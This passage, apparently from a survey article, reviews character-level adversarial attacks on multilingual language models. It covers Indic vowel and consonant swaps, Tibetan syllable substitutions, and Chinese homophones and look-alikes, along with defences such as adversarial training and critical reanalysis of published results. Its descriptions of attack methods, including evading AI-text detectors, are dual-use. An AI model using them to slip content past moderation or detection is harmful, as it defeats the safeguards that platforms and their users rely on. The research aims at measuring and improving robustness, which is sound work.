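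The study also covered two sentence-pair tasks. In one, the models judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. Sound-based changes to the first sentence lowered IndicBERT's accuracy from 71.4% to 26.8%, and changes to the second, which is about half as long, lowered it to 18.3%.

The other task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, is less informative because the models averaged only 56% to 61% before the attack. That is not far above chance, and near-chance predictions can change for almost any reason. Sound-based changes reduced XLM-R's score from 50% to 3% on the Hindi pairs and from 81% to 27% on the Gujarati pairs.

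### Kind of change or size of search?

In the table above, random changes do the most damage and shape-based changes the least. But the attacks didn't have the same number of candidates to try. Against IndicBERT, the average word had about 5.0 random candidates, 3.6 based on sound and 1.3 based on shape. Even if every candidate were equally harmful, the attack with more of them would succeed more often. If each candidate has an independent probability $q$ of changing the label, the probability that at least one of $n$ candidates works is

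$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With a made-up $q$ of 0.2, this gives 67% for random changes, 55% for sound-based ones and 25% for shape-based ones, the same ranking as in the results.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that larger pools of candidates help explain the order. They also report that IndicBERT and XLM-R resisted shape-based changes much better than sound-based ones, while MuRIL and mBERT were about equally vulnerable to both. The candidate counts from their detailed results suggest a simpler explanation for this difference too:

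| Model | Candidates per word, sound | Candidates per word, shape | Accuracy gap between the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT | 3.6 | 1.3 | 18.6 points |
| XLM-R | 3.5 | 1.2 | 13.6 points |
| mBERT | 3.5 | 2.2 | 5.8 points |
| MuRIL | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 points |

The two models that seemed to resist shape-based changes were tested on only about half as many of them. The reviews were the same, so the attacks on these models apparently used a shorter list of look-alikes. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack had about 2.1 shape-based candidates per word for IndicBERT and XLM-R. The gap shrank to between five and six points when the attack changed the first sentence.

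A separate test with synonyms shows the same pattern across languages. IndicBERT's accuracy fell to 16.0% on Hindi reviews, where words had 10.8 synonyms on average, but stayed at 79.1% on Tamil, where words had only 1.1. Giving every attack the same number of candidates per word would show whether sound-based changes are really more harmful than shape-based ones.

### Differences between languages

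The next table splits the sound-based attack on IndicBERT into its parts:

| Language | No attack | Vowel length only | Consonants only | Sibilants only | All sound changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.8% | 48.6% | 37.6% | 86.5% | 29.0% |
| Bengali | 95.5% | 45.6% | 36.8% | 85.0% | 25.6% |
| Malayalam | 93.9% | 51.7% | 55.8% | 86.4% | 34.8% |
| Tamil | 94.8% | 34.6% | 92.2% | 94.5% | 33.4% |
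| Bodo | 85.9% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 78.4% | 13.8% |

Changing only vowel length halved the accuracy on Hindi. Ghosh and colleagues write that consonant changes do more damage in most languages except Tamil, but in their figures Malayalam and Bodo are exceptions too. Tamil script has no separate letters for sounds such as *kha* and *gha*, so the attack had few substitutes to choose from and consonant changes had almost no effect. Sibilant changes had little effect in any language because few words contain a sibilant.

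The study gives no such breakdown for shape-based changes, so it can't show how much damage reordered conjuncts do or whether look-alike letters cause nearly all of it.

After character changes, IndicBERT was more accurate on the four Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) than on the seven Indo-Aryan languages, which include Hindi and Bengali. Its accuracy averaged 32% on the Dravidian languages and 27% on the Indo-Aryan ones after sound-based changes, and 59% and 41% after shape-based changes. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this is because Dravidian words are longer, so changing one character alters less of the word. In the reviews, Malayalam words averaged almost nine characters and Hindi words about four.

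Bodo had the lowest accuracy, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to a lack of training data. They extend this result to the whole Sino-Tibetan family, but Bodo was the only member they tested. The other three models scored below 50% on Bodo even before the attack.

### When the change makes another word

Changing a vowel's length can produce a different word. In Hindi, दिन (*din*) means "day" and दीन (*dīn*) means "wretched", while पिता (*pitā*) is "father" and पीता (*pītā*) is "drinks". Some of the most common words differ in the same way, such as कि ("that") and की ("of"). Lengthening the built-in vowel can also change the meaning, as when कम (*kam*, "less") becomes काम (*kām*, "work"), but this attack can't make that change because it only replaces or reorders existing characters and doesn't add new ones.

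Consonant changes carry the same risk. खाना (*khānā*) is "food" and गाना (*gānā*) is "song", while भरना ("to fill") differs from मरना ("to die") only in its first letter, and the two letters, भ and म, look alike. Unlike Alshemali and Kalita's Arabic attack, this one doesn't seem to discard altered words that appear in a dictionary. It relies on automatic similarity scores with a threshold of 0.6, lower than the 0.8 in *TextBugger*, although the two studies measure similarity differently.

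Ghosh and colleagues did ask people to judge the results. Three native speakers of Hindi and three of Bengali labelled 50 reviews in their language and rated the grammar out of 5. Each cell gives the figure for the original reviews, then for the altered ones:

| Language and change | Correct labels | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, sound | 94%, 90% | 4.6, 4.3 |
| Hindi, shape | 98%, 86% | 4.6, 3.8 |
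| Hindi, random | 94%, 86% | 4.6, 3.4 |
| Bengali, sound | 91%, 82% | 4.2, 3.9 |
| Bengali, shape | 94%, 80% | 4.2, 3.7 |
| Bengali, random | 98%, 68% | 4.3, 3.4 |

These figures weaken the case that random changes are the best attack. Random changes lowered people's accuracy on Bengali by 30 points and IndicBERT's by 77, so up to two fifths of the model's loss may come from reviews that people misread too. Shape-based changes lowered people's accuracy by 12 to 14 points, considerably more than the Chinese attack by Wang, Liu and colleagues.

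The results for sound-based changes look better, but the native speakers heard those reviews as audio rather than reading them. Someone who hears spellings like करेनी read aloud may not notice a slightly longer vowel, whereas a moderator sees the wrong letter. The test therefore shows that the altered words sound similar to the originals, but not how easily people can read them.

### Attacks on Tibetan syllables

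Tibetan script is related to Devanagari and also attaches vowel signs to consonants. A dot separates each syllable from the next, so an attacker can easily alter the text by syllable as well as by letter or word.

TSAttacker, which Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2023), in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, introduced, replaces whole syllables. It uses a collection of 7,652 syllable vectors learned from ordinary text, and considers any syllable whose vector is within 45 degrees of the original's. For each syllable $i$, it finds the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most, by an amount $\Delta P_i$. It then combines this with the syllable's importance score $S_i$ to decide which replacements to make first:

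$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \times \Delta P_i.$$

Cao and colleagues tested it on two sizes of CINO, an encoder for minority languages in China, each trained for three tasks:

| Task | Model | Accuracy before and after | Reported success rate | Syllables changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | Base | 67.3%, 30.9% | 76.1% | 1.6 of 16 |
| News titles | Large | 68.5%, 34.2% | 74.9% | 1.7 of 16 |
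| News articles | Base | 75.8%, 37.2% | 71.2% | 39 of 689 |
| News articles | Large | 75.0%, 42.2% | 67.0% | 42 of 689 |
| Positive or negative | Base | 74.3%, 51.9% | 63.8% | 2.9 of 28 |
| Positive or negative | Large | 77.6%, 51.0% | 65.7% | 2.7 of 28 |

The success rates are higher than the falls in accuracy would suggest. The program seems to count any change of label as a success, even when the model was wrong at first and the attack made it right. With only two labels, the two effects can be separated. For the base model in the fifth row, let $a$ be the share of all texts that went from right to wrong and $b$ the share that went from wrong to right:

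$$a - b = 0.224, \qquad a + b = 0.638.$$

This gives $a = 0.431$ and $b = 0.207$. The attack therefore changed about 58% of the model's correct labels to wrong ones, and about 80% of its wrong labels to correct ones. The 51.9% accuracy after the attack overstates the model's robustness, since only about 31% of the texts were labelled correctly both before and after it.

TSAttacker's substitutes appear in similar contexts to the originals, but they needn't look or sound like them, or mean the same. A later attack chooses them by shape. To build TSCheater, Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024), in *TSCheater*, compared pictures of 18,833 syllables and treated pairs with a similarity above 0.8 as possible substitutes. They also tested TSTricker, which uses BERT-type models to predict substitutes from context. These results are for attacks on single syllables, with the base version of CINO as the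 victim:

| Attack | Titles: accuracy lost, letters changed | Positive or negative: accuracy lost, letters changed |
|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 36.5 points, 5.1 | 22.4 points, 8.1 |
| TSTricker | 54.1 points, 5.3 | 47.3 points, 9.2 |
| TSCheater | 56.2 points, 2.6 | 43.9 points, 4.8 |

TSCheater did far more damage than TSAttacker while changing about half as many letters. Both attacks rank syllables with the same formula, so the improvement must come from the substitutes, and TSCheater may also have had more of them to try.

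Human raters judged 377 of TSCheater's texts acceptable, compared with 167 of TSAttacker's and 49 of TSTricker's. Of the 377, 215 came from a version that replaces whole words and 162 from the syllable version, which is slightly fewer than TSAttacker's total. The paper doesn't give the number of texts rated for each attack, so these totals don't show which attack had the highest acceptance rate. Cao and colleagues say that TSCheater could also work for Devanagari, but they tested it only on Tibetan.

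### Later work on Indian languages

Recent studies have mostly examined other kinds of change. Two of them concern detectors of AI-written text, which attackers try to evade. *IndicDetect* (2026) covers Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and its attacks include paraphrases, misspellings and irregular spaces. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) also replaces the Hindi letter र (*ra*) with a Latin "r". That substitution is easier to catch than replacing ब with व, because a program can flag any word that mixes two scripts.

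*Robustness of LLMs to Transliteration Perturbations in Bangla* (2025) tests language models on mixed scripts by rewriting words or sentences of Bengali in another script. One version of the test rewrites the words that matter most to the answer. The paper reports that these changes expose weaknesses in the models. Rewriting a whole word is much more visible than lengthening one vowel.

The nearest work on defences also uses Bengali. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) trained five encoders on attacked texts, then attacked them again by replacing words or rephrasing sentences. The strongest attack, BAE, an English method that uses BERT to choose new words, still succeeded 51.7% of the time after training on every kind of attack in the study and 56.2% after training on paraphrases alone. Ahmed and colleagues haven't published matching results for undefended models, so the total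 benefit of the training is unknown.

MuRIL was the most robust of their five encoders. BAE succeeded against it 40.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% against IndicBERT. But IndicBERT was more robust than MuRIL on the Bengali reviews in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. It kept 25.6% accuracy after sound-based changes and 43.7% after shape-based ones, while MuRIL kept 19.3% and 21.4%. Robustness to new words evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to altered letters, even allowing for IndicBERT's shorter list of look-alikes.

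No published study seems to have tested a defence against changed vowel signs or reordered conjuncts, or measured how well large language models handle them. Ghosh and colleagues leave both questions to future work. A dictionary could flag वेकार and पुत्सक, but not मरना or दीन, which are ordinary words. Giving short and long vowels the same code, as Si and colleagues did with Chinese homophones, would make a model immune to changes of vowel length but would also merge दिन with दीन. Adversarial training is another obvious defence to try, ideally with reordered conjuncts left out of the training data and used only in the test.

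## Applying English attacks and defences to Chinese and other scripts

Most of the attacks described so far keep the English search procedure and change only the substitutes. Liu, Cai and Qi tested how well this works in Chinese. They started from English attacks that replace whole words, and exchanged each part that depended on English:

- Jieba divides the text into words, which spaces do in English.
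- HowNet, a dictionary that describes each word by basic units of meaning, takes the place of the English word list WordNet. The attack tries the five words closest in meaning.
- XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, predicts replacements from context. Liu, Cai and Qi chose it because other common models predict only single Chinese characters.
- A multilingual encoder checks that the altered text stays similar to the original, with a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

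They kept the importance scores, the word-by-word search, and two rules from English attacks: never alter words such as "but" and "I", or the same word twice. For comparison, they added homophones and look-alikes, which have no close English equivalent.

The main test used 500 shopping reviews to attack a BERT classifier. Four volunteers then rated 30 altered texts from each attack on a scale of 1 to 5, both for fluency and for how well the text still fitted its original label. They rated only texts that had passed the similarity check.

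| Substitutes | Success, no similarity check | Success with check | With check, after adversarial training | Fits label | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet words | 81.2% | 56.5% | 43.3% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Model predictions | 53.7% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Homophones | 74.1% | 49.6% | 35.9% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Look-alikes | 43.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| All four | 96.0% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 3.1 | 2.9 |

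The English methods clearly work in Chinese if success means changing the classifier's answer. HowNet words had the highest success rate of any single kind of substitute, but also the worst ratings. Liu, Cai and Qi explain that the model could usually handle common synonyms, so the successful substitutes tended to be distant ones. Some changed the meaning. In a hotel review, XLM-RoBERTa replaced 没有Wi-Fi ("no Wi-Fi") with 使用Wi-Fi ("use Wi-Fi"), which removes a complaint, so the classifier's switch from negative to positive is partly reasonable. The paper's English translation still reads "There is no WiFi" after the change.

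The 96.00% for all four kinds together includes the two Chinese kinds, so it doesn't measure how well English attacks transfer. Liu, Cai and Qi write that combining the four kinds reduced fluency only slightly, but the combined attack's fluency score of 2.9 is the second lowest in the table.

A second test reached a success rate of 98.16% against what the paper calls an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The data were news items labelled by topic, such as sport or culture, so this was another classification test. The similarity check had almost no effect here (98.02%), and success with HowNet words rose from 74.94% to 75.00%. The check apparently rejected almost nothing, although the attack changed over a third of the words. The fluency ratings for the news texts also contain an error. The combined attack scored 3.43, reportedly 2.53 below the originals,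 which would put the originals at 5.96 on a five-point scale.

For adversarial training, they attacked 1,000 training reviews and trained the model further on the successful attacks. The largest improvement they report, 49.32%, is the relative drop in the success rate with look-alikes, which fell from 31.02% to 15.72%, or about 15 percentage points. The combined attack still succeeded 60.34% of the time. They don't report how the training affected accuracy on unaltered reviews.

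### What becomes of each letter operation

*TextBugger* alters an English word by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters or replacing a letter with a look-alike. Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined all four methods before building Argot and found that only some carry over to Chinese.

The insert attack, which puts a space inside a word, is easy to undo in Chinese because ordinary Chinese has no spaces between words. Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat splitting a character, as in 炸 to 火乍, as the nearest equivalent. People also insert stray characters, as in 没t有.

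"Foolish" is still readable with a letter deleted ("folish"), but deleting a Chinese character removes a whole unit of meaning, as when 不好 ("bad") becomes 好 ("good"). Argot deletes only components of characters, as one way to find look-alikes.

**Swap.** The characters of a longer word can change places, as in 赌博 to 博赌, but the parts of a single character can't.

Replacing characters offers far more options in Chinese than in English. *TextBugger* used three pairs of look-alikes (l and 1, o and 0, a and @), while Chinese has thousands, as well as homophones.

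*TextBugger* also replaces whole words with near-synonyms, but the two Chinese studies disagree on how well this works. In Argot, synonyms did worse than homophones and look-alikes, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that common English methods can't transfer directly. Liu, Cai and Qi found that words from HowNet did better than homophones and look-alikes on reviews. The likely reason for the difference is that Argot used a synonym dictionary, whereas HowNet's five closest words can be quite far in meaning from the original. If so, word-swapping attacks in Chinese involve a trade-off between keeping the meaning and succeeding often, much as TextFooler did in English.

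The same operations have different effects in other scripts. Some of these examples are constructed:

| Script | Insert | Delete | Swap | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | f oolish | folish | fooilsh | fo0lish |
| Chinese | 没有 → 没t有 | 不好 ("bad") → 好 ("good") | 赌博 → 博赌 | 很 → 狠 |
| Korean | 쓰레기 → 쓰@레기 | 감기 ("a cold") → 가기 ("going") | 한 → ㅎ나 | 한 → 함 |
| Arabic | كاتب → كَاتِب | كتاب ("book") → كتب ("books") | كتاب ("book") → كاتب ("writer") | كتاب ("book") → كباب ("kebab") |
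| Hindi | कम ("less") → काम ("work") | पुस्तक → पुसतक | पुस्तक → पुत्सक | बेकार → वेकार |

Editing one character of an English word usually produces a non-word that readers can repair, whereas in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Indic text it often produces another real word. Arabic vowel marks are the main exception, since an attacker can insert several without changing a letter, as Alajmi and colleagues did.

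A program written for English may also make errors that no typist would make, and miss errors that are specific to another script. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Hindi word स्कूल ("school") misspelled as सकउल. The misspelling splits the conjunct स्क into two letters and replaces the vowel sign with a separate vowel letter. English has no equivalent error, so a list of English letter operations wouldn't include it.

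Liu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test Argot's methods on Korean or Japanese, but they expect them to work because they think both languages are pictorial like Chinese. They are wrong about Korean, which is written in an alphabet.

### A 10% perturbation rate in two scripts

The review 很不错呀，已经用了半个月了 has 12 characters and about nine words. A close English version, "very good, I've been using it for half a month", has 35 letters and ten words. Now take texts ten times as long with the same proportions, and an attacker who changes one letter or character in each altered word:

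| Limit | English (350 letters, 100 words) | Chinese (120 characters, 90 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters | 35 letters, in 35% of the words | 12 characters, in 13% of the words |
| 10% of words | 10 letters, or 2.9% of all letters | 9 characters, or 7.5% of all characters |

If the limit applies to characters, the English attacker can alter almost three times as large a share of the words. If it applies to words, both attackers can alter the same share, but each change in Chinese alters more of the word, since one character is 75% of the average Chinese word in this example and one letter is 29% of the average English word. Neither limit makes the two attacks equal, so a perturbation rate is useful mainly for comparing attacks on the same script.

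Even within Chinese, the percentage of words changed by one attack can't be compared directly with the percentage of characters changed by another. With the similarity check, the combined attack by Liu, Cai and Qi changed 32% of the words in the reviews, while Argot changed 37% of the characters when it attacked a standard BERT.

In *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023) used the same program to make random character errors in 10% of the words of each French, Arabic and Chinese sentence, then translated the sentences into English. BLEU, a score for translation quality, fell by 45% for French and 29% for Arabic, but only 4% for Chinese. Most Chinese words have only one or two characters, so a program designed for alphabetic words may have found little to change. The small drop therefore does not establish that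 the model was robust in Chinese.

### When the similarity model misreads the text

A similarity model can wrongly treat a disguised word as a change in meaning, as when 狠 replaces 很. In one review, Liu, Cai and Qi's attack changed 不好 ("not good") to the homophone 部好, which a model may interpret as "department good".

Li, Du and colleagues measured something close to this. For *TextShield*, they restored the words in thousands of disguised posts by hand, then used a similarity model from Baidu to compare each post with its restored version. The two versions mean the same thing to anyone who understands the disguise, so the scores should have been close to 1. They averaged 0.878 for abusive posts and 0.866 for pornographic ones. A check that required 0.9 on this scale would presumably reject many disguises that real people use successfully. (Liu, Cai and Qi used a different model, so their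 0.9 may be stricter or more lenient.)

The check can also reject the wrong attacks. In the review test, it reduced the success of homophone substitutions by a third but that of words predicted by XLM-RoBERTa by only a tenth, although the volunteers thought homophones preserved the label much better. This may be because a fluent word can pass even if it changes the meaning, as with the Wi-Fi complaint. The comparison may make the check look worse than it is, because without it the homophone attack changed 55% of the words, and some of the rejected texts may have been hard to read. Ratings of the rejected texts would show whether they were.

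If an attack counts as successful only when the altered text passes a similarity check, its success rate depends partly on how well the checking model handles the script. A model that handles one script poorly could make an attack look less successful in that language than in another, even if readers understood the altered text equally well in both.

### Three reasons why English defences fit Chinese badly

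Li, Du and colleagues gave three reasons in 2020 for designing a separate defence for Chinese. They have aged differently.

They argued that Chinese has a very large set of characters, more than 50,000, each with its own meaning, so that changing one can alter a text drastically and Chinese classifiers are "inherently more vulnerable". The size of the character set still matters, because a wrong character is usually a valid one. But their own results don't support the claim about vulnerability. They also tried TextShield on English film reviews, without the sound features, and attacked both versions with the *TextBugger* search. Each cell gives the success rate without the defence, then with it:

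| Classifier | English film reviews | Chinese abuse | Chinese pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 88.0%, 26.5% | 86.0%, 21.9% | 83.9%, 23.6% |
| BiLSTM | 78.2%, 28.5% | 89.1%, 23.8% | 84.6%, 28.9% |

The undefended TextCNN was about equally easy to fool in both languages, but successful attacks altered fewer words in English (1.6 on average, compared with 2.1 to 2.2 in Chinese). The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. It still suggests that a defence designed for Chinese can work in English with few changes.

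Their second reason was the lack of word boundaries, which makes spelling correction harder. This matters much less now, because large language models don't need a segmenter and the best ones restore disguised messages with few errors. However, their tokenizers can still join characters across word boundaries.

Finally, Li, Du and colleagues expected adversarial training to work poorly because people can alter each character in so many ways that a training set covers only a few of them. I think this reason holds up best. Training on one set of changes does help against similar ones, but hardly anyone has tested Chinese defences against kinds of change missing from their training data. Recent models also handle some kinds of change better than others. GPT-5.5, for example, did better with split characters than with symbols from other scripts. The researchers also noted that nobody had an automatic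 attack for producing Chinese training examples, but Argot, which appeared the same year, removed that obstacle.

### One method, several languages

Experiments that apply one method to several languages are better evidence for comparing scripts than results from different papers. AraBERT's accuracy was 2% under added vowel marks and IndicBERT's was 28% under sound-based changes, but this doesn't mean that Arabic is easier to attack, because the studies used different models, texts, limits and numbers of candidates.

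The broadest is MulTypo, the typing-error benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. It makes the four letter operations in 12 languages, following each language's keyboard. A replaced letter becomes a neighbouring key, for instance, and two letters swap places only if different hands type them. The program leaves numbers alone, so that it doesn't change the answer to a maths problem. The table shows how much of its score each model family lost, relative to clean text, with errors in 10% of the words:

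| Models | English | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | gained 2.0% | 11.9% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| OLMo | 3.0% | 15.8% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training data and Latin script, and that English consistently does best. The evidence is good for Hindi, where all three model families lost more performance than in English. The evidence for the general rule is weaker, because Qwen lost slightly more in English than in Arabic or Russian, and more than in French or German. The averages also cover different tasks in different languages, and errors reduced performance far more on maths problems than on sentence inference, so the tasks may explain part of the difference between languages.

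MulTypo's keyboard-based errors looked more natural than random ones in English, but not in Arabic. Native speakers judged 15 sentences with each kind of error. In English, they found 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural and 4.8 of those with random errors. In Arabic, the figures were 6.0 and 6.6. MulTypo leaves out Chinese because people type it through Pinyin, and it doesn't cover Korean.

In a similar study, *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) found the opposite pattern, with almost every model losing more performance in English than in other languages. They suggest that this is because models start from higher scores in English. The two studies also used different kinds of errors. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues took theirs from corrections that people had made to Wikipedia, and according to Zhao and colleagues, that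 collection includes some replacements with words of a different meaning. Whether English is unusually robust seems to depend on which errors a researcher chooses.

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of AI-written text in eight languages, including Arabic and Chinese. Its attacks insert, replace and delete characters, and add zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen. The F1 score of one well-known detector, Binoculars, fell from 75.9 to 45.6 out of 100 across all the languages. These detectors look for statistical signs of machine writing, so the result doesn't show how the same changes would affect a model that has to understand the text.

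### Does training in one language protect another?

Pan and colleagues tested this directly. They trained one model to translate several languages into English, adding character errors only to the French training sentences, then tested it on errors in every language. The table gives BLEU scores before and after adding the French errors to the training data:

| Source language | Clean text | Text with errors |
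|---|---|---|
| French | 41.1, 40.5 | 22.5, 37.1 |
| Arabic | 31.9, 32.6 | 22.8, 25.3 |
| Japanese | 16.8, 17.1 | 14.8, 15.6 |
| Chinese | 21.1, 21.6 | 20.3, 21.0 |

French recovered most of the points it had lost to the errors. Arabic recovered 2.5 of the 9.1 points it had lost, a real but limited gain. The Chinese gain of 0.7 means little because the score on clean text also rose by 0.5. In a separate experiment with related languages, German, Spanish and Italian gained 2.4 to 3.5 points from French errors, not much more than Arabic did. The benefit therefore did not require sharing an alphabet with French. However, it almost disappeared when each related language had its own encoder, the part of the model that reads the source text.

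Stickland and colleagues tested whether training on English errors helps a model handle errors in other languages. They trained XLM-R on English questions about flights, with added typing errors, capitals and abbreviations, then tested it on questions with realistic errors in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. On one task, marking details such as the departure city, the average F1 rose from 62.3 to 74.6, and then to 80.7 with further pretraining on Wikipedia corrections in many languages. The score on clean questions also rose, from 71.5 to 84.1, so about two thirds of the total gain came from general improvement in the model rather than resistance to errors. Four of the five languages use the Latin alphabet, so the average shows little about how much English errors helped with Hindi.

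Indirect evidence suggests that learning from several languages can make models more robust. *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets* (Manafi and Krishnaswamy, 2024) compared 13 pairs of related languages and found that models trained in the better-resourced language were somewhat more robust to certain changes in the other. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that MuRIL's broader vocabulary, which covers many Indian languages, made it more robust than encoders built only for Bengali, but they haven't tested this.

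All these experiments on training across languages used random or accidental errors, or changes to words. None tested whether English adversarial training protects a model against an attacker who uses Chinese homophones, Korean jamo or Indic vowel signs. There is some reason to doubt that it protects against homophones, because language experts who listed the kinds of error in the data collected by Stickland and colleagues found homophone errors only in Chinese. The researchers then left Chinese out of their tests because the experts judged only 86% of the altered Chinese sentences realistic.
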